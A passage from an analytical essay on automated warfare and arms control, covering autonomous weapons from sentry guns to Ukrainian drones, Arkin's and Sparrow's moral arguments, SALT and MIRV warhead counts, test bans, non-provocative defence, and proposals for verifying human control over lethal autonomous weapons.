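Armies automated some fixed defences, much as Stares and Tottie had expected. Makin (2008), in *Future Warfare or Future Folly*, described armed sentry systems in South Korea and on the border of Gaza that could operate fully autonomously. The Israeli system identified targets by movement alone and could not tell one person from another. The army marked "kill zones" on the ground to keep people out and avoided the problem of discrimination by treating anything that moved inside them as a target. Mobile robots were less advanced. The machine-gun robots that the US Army sent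 to Iraq in 2007 were remotely controlled.

It can be hard to tell whether a person made the final decision to attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Libyan government forces had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer insisted that the drone still needed someone to press the button.

By 2025 automation was most advanced in finding targets and in the last moments of an attack. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources in Israeli intelligence said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each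 target independently.

In Ukraine, jamming often cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Engineers responded with software that keeps a drone on course for the last stretch, after the operator has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Half a century earlier, Stares and Tottie had warned that radio links to unmanned aircraft would be the weak point of an automated system in Europe.

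| System | Finding the target | Choosing the target | Carrying out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo White | Sensors and computers | Officer at a screen | Piloted aircraft with automatic bomb release |
| Brimstone, original version | Missile's radar | Missile's computer | Missile |
| Lavender, as Abraham described it | Software | Officer, often within seconds | Mainly piloted aircraft |
| Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | Operator watching video | Operator | Drone |

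Barnaby was right about the direction of change. Commanders now watch battles on screens through the cameras of unmanned aircraft, and he was roughly right about when missiles would be able to choose their own targets. But war was not completely automated by 2016, or even by 2025. He seems to have been forecasting what would be technically possible, though, and armies do not always use the technology they have.

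Barnaby's larger mistake was about the kind of war automation would produce. The book's publicity described a future war "fought without human confrontation". The closest example came in December 2024, when a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, but people steered the machines from a distance and Russian soldiers occupied the positions. By early 2025, Ukrainian officials attributed about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones. The machines also did not make armies much less dependent on people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that precision weapons and unmanned vehicles place heavy new demands on training and logistics, and require organisations devoted to finding targets.

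### Would machines be more humane than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the opposite moral argument to Barnaby's. Soldiers kill civilians partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted, and robots are not. In Makin's account, Arkin also argued that a robot could carry better sensors and combine information from more sources. Above all, it does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching figure is armed may die, but an army can accept the loss of a robot that waits. Arkin proposed programming robots with the laws of war and letting them fire only when obliged to. He claimed that they could do better than soldiers, though not that they would be perfect.

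A disaster two years after Barnaby's book supports Arkin. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them.

But in March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. This time the computer had wrongly classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that the debate about future weapons has neglected air defences like these, whose critical functions are already partly automated. Together, the two cases suggest that a person is a poor safeguard when there is no time to question the machine,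 and that removing the person would not have saved the Tornado.

Arkin's critics doubt that a robot could apply the laws of war. Makin gives the example of having to tell a soldier in camouflage, lying ready to shoot, from a child in khaki playing with sticks. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2008, and a modern system might well pass that test. But the laws of war also require attackers to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, added that a battlefield can produce a vast number of unfamiliar situations at once, with unpredictable results. An army therefore could not establish that its robots were better than soldiers by testing them only in conditions it had foreseen. This does not refute Arkin, because soldiers also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

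The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the commander if a machine chooses its own targets. Makin replied that soldiers also act independently and unpredictably, and that a commander who has tested a system properly can judge the risk of using it. This reply works well when the commander has been careless. But when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still kills the wrong person, it leaves the commander responsible for something he or she could not have foreseen, whereas a court can at least try a soldier who commits a crime against orders.

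Prospect has suggested that people be on the battlefield to weigh moral decisions while machines make the tactical ones. Westmoreland had wanted people to make the tactical decisions. The division is difficult in practice because many decisions are both moral and tactical. Judging whether a man beside a road is planting a bomb, for example, is a tactical decision that also settles whether it is permissible to kill him.

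Arkin's case is strongest at sea or against tanks in open country, where there are few civilians and targets are easy to recognise, and weakest in towns. It also depends on an army wanting its machines to be restrained. Abraham's sources said that Israeli commanders had permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant that Lavender marked, which the Israeli military disputed. A more accurate or less emotional system would still have applied the limit that commanders set. Barnaby's worry about killing "without regret" is most convincing here, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders that they find repugnant, while a robot could refuse only if its army had programmed it to.

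## Why treaties fell behind and what Barnaby proposed

Governments can restrain their own commanders by agreeing with each other to give up a weapon. By 1974, Barnaby thought diplomats were going about this in the wrong order.

### The case against small steps

In the preface he signed to SIPRI's 1974 yearbook, Barnaby answered the diplomats who expected small agreements to build trust for larger ones. They wanted to begin by banning weapons of little military value, or by keeping weapons out of places where armies have little use for them. His reply had roughly five steps:

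1. Building trust in this way takes a long time.
2. Meanwhile, rapid advances in weapons create periods of instability, which become more intense.
3. Sooner or later one of these periods will coincide with a severe crisis, perhaps under an irresponsible leader.
4. To be safe, governments must either prevent all wars or abolish nuclear weapons, and abolition is the easier of the two.
5. Time spent negotiating partial measures is time lost for negotiating disarmament.

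In his mid-1970s essay *The Need for Nuclear Disarmament*, Barnaby reviewed the treaties that had kept weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the sea-bed, and asked who wanted a military base on Venus.

The third step is the strongest, because small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were one per cent a year, the chance of at least one such war in 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Barnaby gave no figure, and nobody knows the right one, but the reasoning holds for any risk that does not shrink over time.

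The second step is less secure. In the same yearbook, Goldblat wrote that accurate multiple warheads might threaten missiles in fixed silos, but neither side could hope to destroy all the other's retaliatory forces, mainly because of the missiles on submarines. New weapons made parts of each force vulnerable, but they did not clearly make the overall balance worse every year.

The fifth step is the weakest. The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried to negotiate general and complete disarmament. They agreed on principles in 1961 but got no further than rival draft treaties. Barnaby blamed politicians for abandoning these talks, but the governments disagreed about inspection and about which weapons to give up first; their diplomats had not run out of time. Barnaby wrote in the essay that verification problems are easy to solve once governments want an agreement, which implies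 that a lack of political will was a bigger obstacle than a lack of time.

### Ten warheads for one

The first SALT agreements are Barnaby's best example of arms control that limited the wrong thing. In May 1972 the superpowers signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles) for five years, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

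The 31 American submarines due for refitting with Poseidon had 496 tubes between them. Their old Polaris missiles carried up to three warheads each, but all three fell around a single target, so the submarines could attack 496 targets. With ten separately aimed warheads on each Poseidon, they could attack 4,960 without a single new tube. Barnaby's introduction to SIPRI's 1979 yearbook gave figures for the whole American missile force:

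| Missile | Number deployed | Separate targets per missile | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Polaris A-3 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | | **7,274** |

MIRVs had therefore more than quadrupled the number of targets. Barnaby expected the total to reach 8,618 by 1985, with only 48 more missiles. The next agreement, which the two leaders reached at Vladivostok in November 1974, was little better. It limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Barnaby calculated that the two sides' planned forces would then have about 17,000 warheads on missiles alone.

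Goldblat explained that the negotiators had counted launchers because each side had to check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. He knew of no way to tell from orbit whether a missile had one warhead or several. A ban on flight tests would make MIRVs less reliable, but once a side had tested them, nobody could be sure it had not deployed them.

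Barnaby suggested limiting the number and size of missiles instead, because a missile of a given size can carry only so many warheads. His 1979 figures show that this would limit warheads only loosely. Minuteman III and Poseidon could each lift about 1,000 kilograms, but Minuteman III carried three warheads and Poseidon carried ten smaller ones. Better warhead design could keep raising the number that fit on a missile.

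Slow diplomacy was only part of the reason for the failure. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968, over a year before SALT began, and did not deploy them until June 1970, so there was time for a ban. The Americans proposed banning testing and deployment, but with on-site inspections, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment, which would have let it continue testing until it caught up. As Goldblat pointed out, the Soviet Union was unlikely to freeze its own technology while it was behind.

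Barnaby also thought the talks were feeding the arms race. Each side started new programmes as "bargaining chips", to have something to trade, and the 1972 agreements set levels higher than the forces the two sides had when they signed. The bargaining-chip idea was still in use in 2020, when *The Post-INF European Missile Balance* argued that new NATO missiles would give the alliance leverage to bring Russia back to arms control talks.

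### Abolition and its critics

Barnaby's first remedy was to negotiate the abolition of nuclear weapons, as part of a programme leading to general and complete disarmament. He wanted the two sides to disarm together, keeping a rough balance throughout so that neither could blackmail the other.

His case depended on how far governments can be trusted. Supporters of deterrence had to believe that every nuclear-armed government would act sensibly in every crisis for the foreseeable future. Barnaby observed that the nuclear powers did not believe this, since most of them tried hard to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This is a good argument against complacency about deterrence, though a government could answer that it trusts itself and a few others with the bomb, but would not trust 30 countries with it.

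A common objection was that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build the weapons. Barnaby accepted this, but replied that rebuilding an arms industry would be slow and very hard to hide, which would give states time to settle their dispute. In 1962, the American strategist Thomas Schelling had argued that in a crisis between disarmed states, each would fear that the other was about to rearm, and the first to build even a few bombs would have an enormous advantage. Disarmament would make a sudden nuclear war much less likely, but it could turn a crisis into a race to rearm.

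Barnaby answered the charge that abolition was politically unrealistic by arguing that public opinion could force governments to act, as it had in 1963. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb equivalent to 58 million tons of TNT. Public alarm overcame the groups with an interest in testing and produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty. New Statesman (2026) likewise credits scientists in the early campaign against nuclear weapons with getting political leaders to listen.

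The example also suggests a better reason for distrusting partial measures than the one in the preface. A small agreement can weaken public concern that took years to build, even if it takes up little of diplomats' time. People were worried about fallout, and when the tests moved underground, much of the pressure on governments disappeared, although the weapons kept improving. Barnaby came close to this point when he complained that politicians' speeches about each treaty had misled the public into thinking disarmament was making steady progress.

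### Stopping weapons at the test site

Barnaby wanted to slow the improvement of weapons by banning all nuclear tests. In the mid-1970s he called such a ban the most urgent single measure for slowing both the superpowers' arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons. There were 48 nuclear explosions in 1978, 27 Soviet and 10 American. He dismissed the 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, because most recent tests had been smaller than about 200 kilotons.

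Goldblat suggested going further and banning both sides from modernising or replacing their missiles. As the missiles aged, neither government could be confident that they would work, so neither would risk a first strike that depended on nearly all of them working. Retaliation needs much less reliability, so deterrence would survive.

Both proposals deal with research at a stage that outsiders can detect. An underground explosion shakes the ground and a new missile has to be flown, but a calculation in a laboratory can't be observed from outside. Even inspectors inside the building would have trouble judging what the research was for, because the same work can serve different purposes. *Research and Development in (C)BW*, a study of chemical and biological weapons, examined how far basic research can be separated from applied, civil from military, and offensive from defensive. A laboratory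 developing a vaccine against a biological weapon, for instance, may need to grow the organism the weapon would use.

Governments finished negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1996. It has never entered into force, but only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. This is close to the experiment Barnaby wanted, and weapons still improved. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol reported that the United States had given its main submarine warhead a new fuze. The fuze, which did not require a nuclear test, adjusts the height of the explosion to compensate when a warhead is going to overshoot. They estimated that it roughly tripled the American missile force's power to destroy hardened targets.

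### A defence that could not attack

NATO planned to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield if it was losing a conventional war. Its commander, General Bernard Rogers, said in 1983 that it would have to do so fairly quickly, because it lacked the men and ammunition for a long fight. Barnaby and Boeker (1988), in *Non-Nuclear, Non-Provocative Defence for Europe*, did not find the threat credible, since many of the weapons might explode in West Germany and kill the people NATO was defending. They had proposed "defence without offence" in 1982. Barnaby returned to the idea in *The Automated Battlefield*, where, according to Publishers Weekly, he argued that a "conventional non-provocative defensive deterrence" made far more sense than the superpowers' offensive forces.

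In *Disarmament means disarmament*, the British pacifist Howard Clark described the version then popular with peace campaigners. The army would buy anti-tank weapons, ground-to-air missiles and fighter aircraft instead of bombers and other weapons suited to attack. Its missiles would use lasers, radar or heat sensors to find their targets, and each would cost a fraction of the tank or aircraft it destroyed. A smaller force fighting on familiar ground could then stop a larger one. Neighbouring countries would have no reason to acquire more weapons in response, because they would be in danger only if they invaded.

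The plan was compatible with keeping nuclear weapons. In *For a NATO Defensive Deterrent*, Smoke (1988) wanted forces that were plainly incapable of attack, but would have kept enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear strike.

Clark objected that the plan would commit Britain to a technological arms race of its own. Laboratories were already designing counters to weapons that had not reached production, and the advantage of precise missiles would pass as the longbow's had. Barnaby had spent years describing the same cycle and could hardly deny this. He could have replied that some races are more dangerous than others, since a contest between armour and anti-tank missiles costs money but does not tempt anyone to launch a nuclear first strike. That reply is fair, but it means giving up the general complaint against military research and judging each weapon by what it does.

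A second difficulty remains. A border defended by sensors and fast guided missiles is an automated battlefield of the kind that Stares and Tottie feared might fire by mistake. Barnaby recommended this kind of defence in the same book where he worried about machines that kill without regret. The two positions are compatible only if people keep control of the decision to fire, but an army that relies on fast missiles to stop a surprise attack will be under pressure to remove people from that decision.

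Defensive weapons can also support an attack. In October 1973 the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal protected by ground-to-air missiles, and its infantry used anti-tank missiles to hold off Israeli armour. But a week later Egypt sent tanks beyond the range of most of its air defences and lost more than 200 in a day. The war supports one of Barnaby's points, that whether an army can conquer territory depends more on its range, transport and supplies than on any single weapon.

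Clark also pointed out that an attacker chooses when and where to fight, and that a country with no long-range weapons cannot strike the airfields from which an enemy is bombing it. Ukraine has had this problem since 2022 and has responded by building drones that can hit bases and refineries deep inside Russia. *The Tank Is Dead, Oh No It Isn't*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that missiles cannot hold ground and that tanks still matter in Ukraine, although mines and drones have made them much easier to destroy. A country that has lost territory may need offensive forces to get it back.

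Barnaby's belief that technology would favour the defender has otherwise held up well. The European Policy Centre's *Europe may be closer to deterrence than it realises* argues that cheap weapons now let a prepared defender hold off a much stronger power. Its main example is Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and kept about 70 per cent of its missiles after attacks on 13,000 targets. But closing one of the world's busiest shipping lanes is provocative, even if a country does it with short-range weapons from its own coast.

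### Inspectors and whistle-blowers

Barnaby thought governments used verification as an excuse. They had banned biological weapons in 1972 but not chemical ones, he argued, because generals were much more interested in chemical weapons. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention and SALT as evidence that political will solves the verification problem.

Neither example supports him very well. The SALT negotiators avoided the problem by limiting mainly what satellites could see. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that political will can produce a treaty without any means of checking it. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

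Scientists who work on secret weapons can sometimes report what inspectors cannot find, but at great personal risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave the *Sunday Times* details of how it made material for nuclear weapons. The court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In *Scientists, Whistle-Blowers and the Vanunu Affair*, Barnaby asked what researchers should do when they come across secrets that bear on world security, and whether other scientists should help those who go on trial for publishing them. Barnaby had himself questioned Vanunu for the newspaper to check his story, and had later given evidence for the defence.

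Barnaby had less faith in scientists' organisations. In June 1987 he wrote in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* that Pugwash, which he had once run, was fading away with its goal of nuclear disarmament unfulfilled. He thought it too elitist to attract the young, since only about 1,000 of the world's 2.5 million research scientists had ever attended one of its conferences. Kaplan, Pugwash's secretary-general, replied in *Pugwash Is Alive and Well, Thank You* that Barnaby had overlooked the past decade's work. Physics Today later reported that Pugwash workshops had given Soviet and American experts a place to discuss problems in the talks on medium-range missiles, which produced a treaty six months after Barnaby's article.

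### The treaties that cut weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors watch. Barnaby had been right that governments would find ways to verify an agreement they really wanted.

The 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited five kinds of weapon that an army needs for a large invasion, which ECFR's *Under the gun* lists as tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters. The treaty put the idea of non-provocative defence into practice without the new missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 cut long-range nuclear forces, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 led to the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023. The world's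 nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025.

Governments did all this by the gradual route that Barnaby had dismissed, using methods of counting and inspection they had developed since SALT. But small agreements had not built the trust between the superpowers. Their relations were very bad in the early 1980s, after more than a decade of SALT, and improved only when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

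Progress on MIRVs did not last. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned them on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and solved Goldblat's problem by letting inspectors visit a base, pick a missile and count the warheads on it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

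In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The calculations from 1972 then became relevant again. An American Trident missile can carry eight warheads but has recently carried four or five on average, so the United States could add hundreds of warheads without building another missile.

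The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in 2023. Five European states on or near Russia's border decided in 2025 to leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. CEPA reports that most NATO producers of these mines closed their production lines a generation ago and their engineers have since retired, but firms in Poland, Slovakia and the Baltic states are now investing in "smart" mines. This supports Barnaby's argument that although nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make weapons, rearming is slow and visible.

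### Acting before deployment

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, has worked on the problem that the SALT negotiators failed to solve. His method, preventive arms control, is to limit a weapon before armies deploy it, preferably while they are still developing or testing it. Researchers first assess what a new technology could do and how armies might use it. They then ask whether those uses would weaken existing treaties and the laws of war, make a crisis less stable, or endanger people, society or the environment. If so, they propose a limit and a way to verify compliance. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann applied this method to technologies including very small robots and implants in soldiers' bodies.

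This is more selective than Barnaby's approach, since most research can continue. It has worked at least once. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But blinding lasers were easy to give up, because armies had other ways of doing the same job. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general difficulty much as Barnaby had in 1969, saying that by the time a technology's harm is clear, too many people depend on it.

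Autonomous weapons are no longer new. States began discussing them in 2014 under the UN convention that contains the laser ban, and by 2019 had agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. Russia voted against, and the United States joined the opponents the following year. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Its expert group had until the November 2026 review conference to agree on the elements of one. Meanwhile, Ukraine's self-guiding drones went from experiment to regular use.

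An agreement would also face the difficulty that Goldblat described in 1974. An inspector can count drones but cannot tell from the outside whether a person or the software will choose the target, and an army could switch from one to the other with an update. In 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, proposed that armies keep a sealed electronic record of every attack, including what the operator saw and did. The armies would give an international body only a short code computed from each record. If someone alleged a violation, the army would have to produce the record, and any alteration would show because the code would no longer match. The record could prove that a person approved the attack, but the treaty would still have to specify how much time and information that person must have had.
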